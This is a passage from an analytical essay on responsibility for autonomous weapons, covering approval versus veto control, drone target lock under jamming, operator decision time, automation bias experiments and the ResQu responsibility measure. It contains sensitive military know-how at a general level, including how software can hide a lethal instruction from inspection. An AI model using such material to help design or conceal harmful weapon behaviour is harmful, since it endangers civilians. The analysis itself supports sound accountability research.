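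Edwards, who supports Arkin's idea, suggests that having to write such values down could lead programmers and lawyers to develop more objective criteria, perhaps stricter ones than armies use now. He also compares robots with human soldiers, citing a 2006 US military survey in which only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. Johnson notes Arkin's argument that robots need not protect themselves and have no emotions to cloud their judgement.

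These replies weaken the appeal to conscience but don't eliminate it, since one soldier's refusal can sometimes stop a crime. They don't address the clash of interests. An army could address it by publishing its rules and requiring someone outside the unit to approve overrides, though it might not want the enemy to read the rules.

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) raises a more abstract, mathematical objection. It describes a case in which a robot has all the facts but no program can guarantee that the robot will act rightly. An engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch and its source code. The robot should release her if the software can never send a train at workers on the track, and detain her if it can.

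The argument relies on Alan Turing's proof that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could do this. We could then write a second program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. The second program runs forever if the checker outputs "yes" and stops if it outputs "no". When we run the second program on its own text, it stops only if the checker outputs "no", so the checker is wrong about at least this program.

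The engineer can exploit this by placing the deadly instruction right after another program. The switch will carry out the instruction only if that program stops, so a robot that could always detect the danger could also tell whether any given program stops, which Turing proved no computer can do. Englert and colleagues show that the problem remains even if the engineer promises that her software runs quickly.

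They admit that the case is artificial, and it poses little problem for the governor, which compares a limited list of facts with a limited list of rules. The proof shows that no program is right in every case, but a cautious program can still hold fire when it can't establish that a shot is permissible. This may leave the post undefended, a risk people can weigh beforehand.

The result is more relevant to whoever inspects the weapon's code. No single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever run a harmful instruction. Englert and colleagues point out that this matters to a ministry that buys components from a foreign company. The ministry can reduce the problem by requiring software simple enough to check, for example software without open-ended loops.

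### Who could have known about the plumber

With fixed rules, both the officer who specified the gun and the programmer can foresee that it will shoot drivers who miss the light. The planner's engineers can foresee its behavior nearly as well because they chose the costs. But the mechanic who recorded the broken barrier may not have known that this would make the gun quicker to fire. The engineers should have anticipated broken barriers and warned the post.

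When a gun runs on a frozen policy, perhaps nobody can foresee a particular shot. But the developers and testers can know how often it shoots at harmless vehicles in the kinds of traffic they tried, and the commander can know this if they tell her. In the United States, the developers and testers would have trouble claiming that no one had asked them to measure this. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that defence policy explicitly covers the testing of targeting AI, and that supplementary guidance covers AI-specific measures and the conditions in which people will use the AI.

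The policy that changes in use weakens the knowledge condition the most and for the most people. The developers and testers no longer know what rule the gun is following, and the commander may be relying on figures from before delivery. Richard and colleagues think that as methods mature, testers will be able to support narrow claims about changing systems, such as claims about a limited mission. They also want test evidence to expire under set conditions and someone to take ownership of the remaining uncertainty.

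At the post, this could mean rerunning a standard set of test approaches every week and after every attack, and switching off the learning if the gun starts firing at harmless vehicles more often. If the commander skipped the test after Tuesday's attack, she couldn't have known that the gun would shoot the plumber on Thursday, but she knew that nobody had checked what it had learned. If the developers never told her that it was still learning, she has a good excuse, and the developers are to blame for not warning her.

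## Human override: approval, veto and the time to use them

A guard with a stop button might have saved the plumber, whichever rule the gun was using. Her chances of doing so would have depended on what the gun did while she was deciding whether to stop it.

Designers can choose among three arrangements. Under approval, the gun tracks the van, prompts the guard for permission to fire, and holds fire until she gives it. Under veto, it alerts her that it is about to fire and then fires unless she stops it. In the third, people can control the weapon only before they switch it on or launch it. Military writers often call these "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human out of the loop".

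If the guard has stepped out when the van arrives, a gun that needs the guard's approval will not fire, which spares a plumber but lets a bomb reach the gate. A gun that fires unless the guard vetoes it will stop the bomb, but it will also kill the plumber. By choosing between approval and veto, the designers therefore choose which of these errors can happen when nobody is paying attention.

| | Approval | Veto | No intervention after launch |
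|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator sees | A target and a request for consent | A target and a warning that the weapon will fire | At most a picture she can't act on |
| If she does nothing | The weapon holds fire | The weapon fires | The weapon attacks whatever fits its target profile |
| If the link fails before she acts | It waits or aborts, because it has no consent | It waits, aborts or continues, depending on the design | It continues, because it needs no link |

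Designers of a weapon that attacks unless an operator vetoes it must decide what it does when the communication link fails. If it continues, an enemy can remove the operator's veto by jamming the signal, but if it waits or aborts, the same jamming can stop the attack.

### The sentry gun on the Korean border

Outsiders can't always tell which arrangement a weapon uses. Samsung Techwin built the SGR-A1 sentry gun for the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea. According to *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), it can spot people up to two miles away by day and fire a machine gun at them from up to 800 metres. It can also give spoken warnings and recognize signs of surrender, such as raised hands.

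Samsung has said that the gun needs human approval to fire. It told a magazine in 2007 that a person must engage a key before pressing the fire button, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire". Human Rights Watch (2012) also wrote that the gun fires if a human gives the command. But Velez-Green cites Arkin, who proposed the ethical governor, and a university report for the US Office of Naval Research as saying that the gun can fire by itself.

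Velez-Green also quotes the leader of the team that built the robot, who said in 2007 that a human "should" make the final decision to shoot. He infers from this that the robot can make that decision itself. The quote is weak evidence, since an engineer could say the same about a gun that cannot fire without a human. Velez-Green concludes that we can't be sure, and adds that neither Samsung nor South Korea could admit to an autonomous mode if there were one.

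Both accounts could be true if the gun can be switched between modes. After a shooting, investigators would then need to know which mode it was in. If the gun needed the operator's approval to fire, they would ask why she gave it. If it would fire unless she vetoed it, they would ask why she didn't intervene, and also why an officer had chosen that mode.

Velez-Green prefers a veto for this border. An operator who has to approve every shot from several guns could be overwhelmed by waves of attackers, and a sniper could escape in the time she takes to approve a shot. If the gun attacks the wrong people, she can send it a stop signal or someone nearby can switch it off by hand. But Velez-Green admits that stopping the gun might not save the first victims, because the operator probably couldn't foresee the mistake.

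Protection for the first victims therefore depends mainly on where the army puts the gun. Samsung's engineers programmed it to treat any person in the zone as an enemy. Velez-Green considers this reasonable because the zone contains no civilians and most North Korean refugees have to go around it. The safety of a refugee who did cross the zone would depend on the gun recognizing her raised hands.

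### When the link fails

Jamming routinely cuts the link between drones and their operators in Ukraine. A former drone operator, Dmytro Zhluktenko, describes a common remedy called target lock in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. The operator finds and marks a target on the drone's video feed, and software then keeps it in view and steers towards it, so the drone can finish the attack without her. The link can also fail without jamming. The Hornet, an attack drone, communicates by satellite and can lose its connection in a steep dive.

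With target lock, the operator approves a particular object and can't intervene afterwards. If the object she chose is a bus, she can't blame the software for choosing it. But she also has no way to call the drone off if a family walks up to a marked lorry after the link fails. Gunners can't recall a shell either, so this problem isn't new when only a few seconds of flight remain. It gets worse on longer flights because more can change around the target.

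A drone that searches for a target after losing its link is very different from one that doesn't search, even though both "continue" when jammed. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it begins to search by itself. He warns that if the drone flies a long way alone, say 200 kilometres, an error could endanger friendly forces or civilians. The operator of such a drone has approved an area and a kind of target, but not a particular object. Like the user of a heat-seeking weapon, she needs to know what else in the area might look like the target.

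The choice of area can greatly reduce this danger. According to UNIAN, Ukraine said that some of the drones it sent against Russian airbases in June 2025 lost their signal, continued along a planned route, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets. An airbase contains far fewer civilian objects than a town. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that picked and bombed its own target but relied on a map that a person had drawn.

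Investigators may find it hard to establish afterwards what an operator approved. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found readable object-recognition software in the drone's wreckage. Such software can show what a drone was able to look for, but investigators would need other evidence, such as a record of commands, to know whether an operator had marked the target before losing contact. Anews notes that public information doesn't always show how far humans were involved in individual attacks.

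An army can also answer jamming with fibre-optic drones, which are controlled through a trailing cable and so have no radio signal to jam. They now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). As long as the cable holds, the operator can watch the target until impact and turn the drone away. Jamming therefore doesn't force an army to give up the operator's control, although a cable won't suit every mission.

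### How much time the operator has

Even with a perfect link, the operator may not have time to use it. Suppose the air-defence battery's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, approaching at 680 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound. The battery must engage it before it comes within 10 kilometres, which it will do in 14.7 seconds. If the computer takes 5 seconds to classify the missile, the operator has 9.7 seconds left. If two missiles arrive together, she has just under 5 seconds for each.

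In general, if the radar detects an object at distance *D*, the battery must engage it by distance *E*, the object moves at speed *v*, classification takes *c* seconds, and *n* objects arrive together, the operator's time for each is:

*t* = ((*D* − *E*)/*v* − *c*) / *n*

Suppose an operator has 9.7 seconds to veto an attack. She needs 2 seconds to notice a warning, 5 to compare the track with a list of friendly and civilian flights, and 1 to press a button. She can check a single track in 8 seconds, with 1.7 to spare. If two tracks appear at once, she has only 1.7 seconds left for the second after checking the first. That is less time than she needs to notice the warning, so she has no real chance to veto the second attack, however alert she is.

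Requiring her approval wouldn't give her more time. She would have to either let the second missile through or approve firing at it without checking what it was, and approving without checking would protect an airliner no better than leaving a veto unused.

The operator's time to veto a launch also depends on when the battery fires. If it fires as soon as it has classified a track, she has no time to stop the launch, even though 9.7 seconds remain before the deadline. If it waits until the deadline, she gets the full 9.7 seconds, but there may be no time for a second shot if the first misses.

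Waiting would help most when the object is not a missile. An airliner flying at 250 metres a second takes 40 seconds to cover the same 10 kilometres, which leaves the operator 35 seconds after classification. She could check the flight list several times in that period if the battery waits and calculates its deadline from the airliner's actual speed.

There are other ways to give the operator more time. A radar that detects the missiles at 30 kilometres would give the operator about 24 seconds for one missile, or 12 for each of two. A second operator could take the second track. If a ministry pays for neither, a policy stating that a human supervises every launch will be false for the second missile.

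Putting one person in charge of more weapons leaves her less time for each decision, just as more missiles do. In 24 Kanal's *Несмотря на то, что россияне подавляют связь*, a representative of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics says that autonomous functions let one operator control more drones at once, which helps an outnumbered army. But if several drones need a decision at the same time, the operator has to divide her attention among them.

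Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders think through their decisions before a mission. They would use simulations to study how a weapon behaves, slowing down fast engagements so that they could work through each decision, and then sign a directive stating what the weapon may do. Her model is the medical directive in which a patient sets out what doctors should do if she can no longer decide for herself. The simulations would also speed up slow systems, such as underwater vehicles that travel for long periods while little happens, because nobody can watch these attentively the whole time.

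This is a sensible way to prepare for the second missile. The commanders could take as long as they needed to decide whether the battery should fire on a track that nobody has time to check, and they would be answerable for that decision. But an operator with 35 seconds might correct a mistake that the directive's signers didn't think of.

### Accepting the computer's answer

An operator with enough time may still accept whatever the computer displays. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on a machine and "algorithm aversion" for the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when there is good reason to accept it.

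Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both on 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described to participants as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

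The participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, people who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer. The chance was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them aware of its limits.

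These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them. The participants also got an average of only 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5. People who do little better than guessing have good reason to take advice from a well-tested system.

In a newer experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task in 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. Across the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9.0 per cent of the time and the cadets 3.9 per cent. In a statistical model restricted to wrong advice, the chance of following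 it was about 18 per cent for the public and 8 per cent for the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but don't claim to have proved it. The cadets volunteered, came from one institution, and took the test three years after the public did. They also got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, although the statistical model adjusts for this.

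The same study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This is doubtful evidence of distrust, because Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they switched to it. Their totals of 1,592 and 516 rounds are close to the number of *all* easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

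The experiment may also understate how much a weapon operator would rely on the computer. The participants gave an answer before they saw the AI's advice, and had to change it to follow the AI. An operator with a veto usually sees the computer's classification first, and follows it by doing nothing. The experiment's advice was also wrong about half the time, whereas an army would expect its battery to be right far more often. In a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people make more errors of over-reliance with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies.

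One response to automation bias is to warn operators about it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines a European Union rule that requires providers of high-risk civilian systems to enable human overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on those systems. Awareness may help an operator who has 35 seconds and a second source of information, but it won't help one who has 1.7 seconds or whose only information is the computer's label.

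### Distance on the screen

The engineer and former US Navy pilot Mary Cummings argued in 2004 that a weapon's interface can act as a "moral buffer", which lets operators distance themselves from what they are doing. They may be far from the people they attack, see them only as symbols on a screen, and come to regard the computer as the authority that made the decision. This may make it easier for them to kill and leave them feeling less accountable afterwards.

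The operator is just as accountable even if she feels less so. If she knows that the red square stands for a vehicle with people in it, she meets the knowledge condition, even if the screen makes it easy not to think about them. But designers who know about this effect share responsibility for it, especially if they leave out information that would have made her hesitate, such as a nearby school. More vivid pictures might lead to worse decisions if they upset the operator. The battery's operator would probably find the words "speed matches an airliner" more useful than a photograph.

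Lavender, an Israeli system, raises the same worry about approval. It searches databases of suspected combatants in Gaza and recommends people as targets. It doesn't fire, so it isn't an autonomous weapon, and humans have to approve the attacks.

Accounts differ on how carefully they did so. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted unnamed intelligence officers, one of whom said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli army replied that its analysts examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, think that the reports of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept.

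Who is to blame for a mistaken strike depends somewhat on which account is right. If officers approved names in seconds, the approval was mostly a formality because someone had organized the work that way. The officers faced no incoming missile, so they could have taken longer. If they took their time but worked to a low standard of confidence, longer checks might have changed little, and the commanders who set the standard bear the most responsibility. In either case, a human's approval would not show that anyone had properly verified the target.

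### When a nominal override justifies blame

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its builders' reputation while harming the operator.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve. The operators thought it meant the valve had closed, but the valve was stuck open. The designers contributed to this mistake by giving the operators a light that didn't show whether the valve had actually closed.

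A veto makes this kind of blame easy, because it seems to satisfy the control condition. After a mistaken launch, an official can always say that the operator could have pressed the button. Suppose the battery shoots down an airliner while in veto mode. Whether that official is right depends on further facts about the operator:

- If the airliner was the second of two tracks and she had 1.7 seconds, she couldn't have prevented the launch. She doesn't deserve blame for it.
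- If she had 35 seconds but her screen showed only the word "missile", she could have pressed the button but had no reason to. She met the control condition but not the knowledge condition.
- If the flight list identified the airliner, but her commander punished crews for stopping launches, she deserves some blame. The commander deserves more, because he made her veto costly to use.
- If she had the time, the information and the authority, and was watching a film, she is to blame. The battery's complexity is no excuse, because stopping the launch required only that she look at the screen.

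Elish's argument is therefore a good warning against assuming that the operator is at fault, but it doesn't show that operators never are. We also have to look at why an operator was unable to act. If she was asleep because she had been drinking, her earlier choice counts against her, as it does for a drunk driver, but if she was asleep at the end of a twenty-hour shift, we should question whoever wrote the roster.

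The hardest case is an operator who had enough time and information but trusted the computer. The West Point results suggest that even well-prepared people sometimes follow wrong advice. If operators failed as often as the cadets did, they would miss about 8 of every 100 wrong classifications. A ministry that made the operator its only safeguard could predict those failures without knowing who would make them, much as the developers of the frozen gun could predict how many lost drivers it would shoot. The ministry therefore couldn't fairly treat each failure as a surprise caused by a bad operator.

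That doesn't excuse every operator who makes the mistake. An operator may have been careless if most trained people would have noticed that the "missile" was flying at an airliner's speed. If most of them would have missed it too, the fault lies with whoever designed the check or approved it without testing it with real crews. Either way, she should have to explain what she saw and when. The inquiry may learn from her account that the second track left her only 1.7 seconds.

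## Task allocation: how much of the outcome a person decides

The operator had only 1.7 seconds for the second track partly because other people had given the computer the jobs of finding and classifying tracks, and given her a veto. Engineers call this task allocation, the division of sensing, judging, deciding and acting between people and machines. It affects what an operator can know and change.

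### Levels, functions and dimensions

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale of ten levels of automation that people still use. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers her all the options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if she approves, and at level 6 it gives her a limited time to veto the action. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first. It always informs her afterwards at level 7, only if she asks at level 8, and only if its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts without involving her.

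A single number can describe how automated one decision is, but most machines do several things. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gives each its own level. A heart monitor, for example, gathers and analyses readings by itself but leaves the treatment to a nurse. The model is meant to help designers decide what to automate. They have to consider the operator's workload, her awareness of the situation, and whether she will become complacent or lose her skills, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

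Paul Scharre of CNAS argues in War on the Rocks that people use "autonomy" for three independent things: the machine's relationship to its human controller, who may have to approve its actions, be able to veto them, or do neither; the machine's complexity, which ranges from a tripwire to software that learns; and the task it performs. Scharre compares a landmine with a toaster. Both work by a simple mechanical switch, and neither needs supervision once someone has set it, so only their tasks explain why the landmine is so much more dangerous. He adds in Just Security that whether autonomy is increasing depends on which of the three we mean.

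### One battery, several descriptions

Suppose the air-defence battery is in veto mode, with fixed rules for classifying tracks. Each scheme describes it differently.

| Scheme | The battery in veto mode |
|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank's levels | Level 6 for launching missiles, level 7 for tracking aircraft, level 1 for choosing its location |
| Parasuraman and colleagues' functions | High automation in gathering information, analysing it and acting; less in deciding |
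| Scharre's dimensions | A person supervises it; it follows fixed rules; its task is to fire missiles |

All three descriptions are correct, so a minister could say that a human supervises every launch, a critic could say that a computer does nearly all the work, and both would be telling the truth.

The battery would not be autonomous under a stricter definition. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* applies researcher David Kaber's framework to ship-defence guns such as the Goalkeeper, which find and fire on incoming missiles much as the battery does. For Kaber, an agent is autonomous only if it can keep itself going in its environment, work without help, and set its own goals. The guns don't set their own goals, so under his framework they are only automated.

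These schemes also register different changes. If the crew switches from vetoing launches to approving them, launching drops from level 6 to level 5, but the machine is no less complex. If engineers replace the fixed rules with a classifier trained on examples, the machine becomes more complex, but launching stays at the same level. Switching to approval affects what the operator can prevent, while adding the classifier affects what anyone can foresee. Investigators who know only the level therefore learn something about the control condition for blame but very little about the knowledge condition.

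### The Defense Science Board's objection

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) urged the US Department of Defense to stop using levels of autonomy. Its task force had reviewed many department-funded studies and found the studies unhelpful to designers. A single level hides the fact that a vehicle performs several functions at once, each with its own division of work between operator and machine, and that these divisions change during a mission. For example, a drone might fly itself to an area and then leave most decisions to its operator once she sees something there.

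The task force also thought that levels led engineers to aim for the wrong thing. Engineers who treat the levels as a ladder will try to make the machine do more by itself, and may neglect how well it works with its operator. The resulting designs tend to fail when conditions change, and armies then need more staff to work around the failures. Some researchers also doubt the finer schemes. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models based on stages of information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

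The Defense Science Board proposed looking at each design in three ways instead of using levels. The first is to ask who does what at each rank. In the battery, the operator handles tracks, her section leader plans the watch, and the commander decides where the battery goes. The second is to follow the division of work through the mission, from planning to shutdown. The third is to look for what an improvement makes worse. For example, engineers might tune the battery so closely to the missiles they expect that it performs badly against a new one.

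This is good advice for designers, but levels are still useful. The task force itself says that Sheridan meant his levels to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, and that others turned them into a roadmap. It is informative to say that launching was at level 6 when the airliner appeared, though calling the battery itself "a level 6 weapon" is misleading.

The task force also reassures commanders that people supervise every autonomous system "at some level". That phrase is too vague to determine who is responsible. A commander who chose the battery's sector at noon was supervising it at some level, but she may have had no way to stop a launch seven minutes later.

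### Measuring the human's share

None of these schemes shows how much difference the operator makes. She may have the final decision and still do whatever the computer recommends. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure this. They ask how well we could predict the outcome if we knew everything the machine had measured, concluded and recommended. If we could predict it perfectly, the human added nothing. The more uncertainty remains, the larger her share:

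Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁, …, *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the action the whole system carries out, such as firing or not firing. *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the machine's measurements of *m* features of the object, such as its speed and height. *Y*ₐ is the machine's analysis, the probability it assigns to each thing the object might be, and *Y*ₛ is the action the machine selects. *H*(*Z*) is the entropy of *Z*, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. To calculate it, we multiply the probability *p* of each possible outcome by log₂ *p*, add up the results and reverse the sign. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The top line of the formula is the average uncertainty left in *Z* once we know all the machine's variables.

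The result runs from 0, when the machine's variables settle the outcome, to 1, when they tell us nothing about it.

Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon that labels each object as a target or not and leaves the decision to an operator. Call the machine's label *Y* and the operator's choice *X*. The weapon always does what she chooses, so *Z* is the same as *X*, and they simplify the formula to:

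Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*)

The short formula leaves out the machine's raw measurements. This makes no difference if the measurements don't help predict her choice once we know the label. But a very clear radar reading may make it more likely that the object really is a missile, and so that she will identify it as one herself. The full formula would then give her a smaller share than the short one.

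For a simple example, suppose the computer recommends firing at half of all tracks. The operator goes against its advice 10 per cent of the time, equally often in each direction and regardless of the raw measurements. Once we know the advice, there is a 0.9 probability that she follows it and a 0.1 probability that she doesn't, so the remaining uncertainty is:

*H*(*X* | *Y*) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

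She is equally likely to depart from the advice whether it is to fire or to hold fire, so she still fires at half of all tracks and *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. Her share is therefore 0.47. If she departed from the advice only 1 per cent of the time, her share would be 0.08.

| How often she departs from the advice | Her share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1 per cent | 0.08 |
| 10 per cent | 0.47 |
| 25 per cent | 0.81 |
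| 50 per cent | 1 |
| 90 per cent | 0.47 |
| Always | 0 |

She changed the outcome for 10 tracks in 100, although her share is 0.47. The share is higher than 10 per cent because it measures unpredictability, and even occasional departures make her choices much harder to predict. It would be a serious mistake to tell a court that she was 47 per cent responsible for a particular launch.

The bottom row of the table is also odd. An operator who always does the opposite of what the computer recommends reverses every outcome, but her share is 0 because we can predict her choices perfectly from its advice.

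### What makes the share large or small

In Douer and Meyer's model of the weapon, the share of the outcome that the operator decides depends largely on how well she can tell targets from other objects, compared with how well the machine can. They measure this ability as the difference between the average readings for targets and for other objects, relative to how much the readings vary. They assume that the operator and the machine observe different features, and that she knows how good the machine is and combines the evidence as well as possible. In their main example, one object in five is a target.

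If the machine's ability is more than twice the operator's, her share of the outcome falls below 20 per cent, and if it is more than three times hers, her share is close to 0. A rational operator with poor information should usually follow a machine with much better information. If the two are equally good, her share is 40 to 60 per cent. If they are equally bad, it rises to between 60 and 80 per cent because the machine's advice is hardly worth following, so a weapon that leaves more of the outcome to the operator can be a worse weapon.

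The operator's share also depends on how closely her values match those built into the machine. The designers may have set it to fire readily because they feared missing a missile, while she cares more about sparing airliners. In one of Douer and Meyer's cases, the machine is three times as good as the operator at telling objects apart. Her share is below 10 per cent when their thresholds for firing are similar, but rises to between 40 and 50 per cent when the thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten. It rises because she has more reason to reject the machine's advice, even though she knows no more about the objects.

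Douer and Meyer also find that approval and veto can give the operator the same share. Their model assumes that she always makes a choice and, as they acknowledge, leaves out the time it takes, so it doesn't matter whether she has to press a button to fire the weapon or to stop it from firing. In practice, the two arrangements differ most when the operator runs out of time or has left her post, and the model excludes both cases.

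Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a human in the loop can be an empty gesture and may expose her to blame for outcomes she hardly affected. They see a choice between taking people out of the loop and limiting weapons' autonomy, since a middle course may keep people there merely to satisfy a rule. They consider it almost certain that future weapons will surpass humans at telling combatants from civilians. That prediction is doubtful where the difference depends on something the sensors can't detect, such as who is using a truck. It also makes the choice look starker than it is because, as Douer and Meyer note, an operator can contribute significantly if she has an independent source of information. The battery's operator would have one if her screen showed civilian flight plans as well as the computer's label.

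### What the share leaves out

The formula counts random choices and mistakes as the operator's contribution, just as it counts judgement. An operator who tossed a coin for each track would have a share of 1, the largest possible, because her choices would be impossible to predict from the computer's advice. An operator who accidentally presses the wrong button once in a hundred tracks has the same share as one who corrects a real error just as often. Douer and Meyer avoid this problem in their main example by assuming a rational operator.

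The formula also does not count an operator's readiness to step in. If an operator carefully checks every track and finds that the computer is right each time, her share is 0, even though she would have caught any mistake.

The measure is an average over many events, and it assumes the probabilities stay the same. If the commander moves the battery to a sector with fewer missiles, or if the operator comes to trust the computer more over time, the old figure may be wrong. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share periodically and testing how sensitive it is to errors in the probabilities.

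An average is also the wrong measure to use after a particular death. Douer and Meyer mention another measure, which gives a person a score of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to what other people did, that would have made her action decisive. If a launch needed only the operator's approval, her action was decisive, so *N* is 0 and her score is 1. If two operators approved the launch and either approval would have been enough, one would have had to refuse for the other's to be decisive, so *N* is 1 and each scores 1/2.

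Douer and Meyer set this measure aside because it applies to a known past event, while designers need to anticipate future ones. An inquiry, however, is concerned with a past event. The same operator could have a share of 0.08 over a year of tracks and a score of 1 for the launch that destroyed an airliner. The low share would suggest that her post adds little to the system, but it would not show that she was unable to prevent this launch.

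### Whether a small share excuses the operator

A person's causal share of an outcome, even when measured accurately, does not establish how much blame they deserve. Suppose three operators each follow the computer's advice 99 times in 100, which gives each a causal share of 0.08, and each approves a launch that destroys an airliner. The first sees only the computer's label. The second can open a list of civilian flights on her screen but never does. The third checks the list every time, but a clerk's error has left the airliner off it.

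The reason for each operator's small share matters more than its size. The first operator fails the knowledge condition, so she has the same excuse as one whose screen shows only the word "missile". The second has no such excuse, and her share is small partly because she was careless. If a small share counted in her favour, operators could reduce their blame by paying less attention. The third did her job, and the inquiry should ask about the clerk and why nobody checked the list.

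In the first operator's case, responsibility shifts towards whoever divided the tasks. That designer gave her an approval button but no information to help her use it, and could have foreseen that she would approve nearly everything. If the designer also told the government that a human verified each target, the claim was false. But the designer isn't automatically to blame for the airliner. The computer might have been very reliable, and the designer might have warned the army that the operator's approval added little. An officer who then relied on her approval as a safeguard would be more at fault than the designer.

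The formula doesn't show that the other 0.92 of the outcome belongs to the designers. The machine's advice depends on what is in the sky as well as on how the designers built it. If a missile arrives and the computer and the operator both identify it correctly, the incoming missile is much of the reason for the launch.

Blame also need not be divided the way a court divides damages. Douer and Meyer compare their idea with comparative responsibility, a legal doctrine that divides fault among the parties, so that one party's share of the damages gets smaller as another's grows. But if two people push a stranger off a cliff together, each can be fully to blame for the death. Likewise, finding that a designer should have displayed the flight list more prominently doesn't make the second operator any less careless.

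American policy may follow the same principle. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, NSPM-11, a US memorandum on AI, places accountability at every level of command. CSIS also wants the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon to cover software that directs other weapons. The definition would then apply to a program that chose the battery's targets from a distant headquarters, even though an inspector examining only the launcher would miss it.

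### Tasks before the engagement

People do part of the target selection long before the crew switches the battery on. Schraagen points out that "target selection" can mean picking out an object during operation or specifying the target's characteristics during development. He also distinguishes what a weapon does by itself, which he calls platform autonomy, from the human decisions about its task and limits, which he calls mission autonomy. Hundreds of people may contribute to those decisions.

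The programmer who writes an air-defence battery's target profile can't know which aircraft will fit it when the battery is in use, so the people who divide the work have to make sure that someone else does. Schraagen therefore goes too far in concluding that a weapon that searches for a class of targets differs only superficially from a guided missile aimed at one object, and that both are ultimately under human control.

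The Defense Science Board's account of drones and ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan shows how such earlier tasks can go wrong. Its task force finished gathering evidence in 2011, and American testing policy has since changed, but the same problems could arise in any army that needs a weapon urgently.

Task allocation begins with the requirements. If an official specifies one operator per battery to save money, the designers will have to leave most of the classifying to the computer. The official has also decided that one person will have to deal with two missiles arriving together, though he may never have thought about that case. The task force found that designers had often divided tasks between people and computers implicitly, without examining the consequences for users. The possible results it lists include avoidable civilian harm and failures that people attribute to "human error".

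Testing the battery with its crew could reveal that the operator had no time for the second track, which a test of the computer alone could miss even if it measured the error rate. According to the task force, no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before American forces received it, because commanders needed the systems for combat. The task force wanted future tests to include the operators and the commanders above them. Urgency can justify fielding a system early, especially one that keeps soldiers away from bombs by disposing of them, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving a system untested for years afterwards.

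The terms of purchase affect who can correct a fault. Contractors owned most of the software in the American systems, so the government had to go back to the original company for every improvement. The task force recommended buying full rights to the software, including the source code, so that another company could change it. If the battery's crews report too many false alarms near an airport, a ministry without those rights may have to wait for the manufacturer to fix the software, though it could switch the battery off in the meantime. The ministry can't fairly use its lack of access to the software as an excuse if its own officials agreed to those terms.

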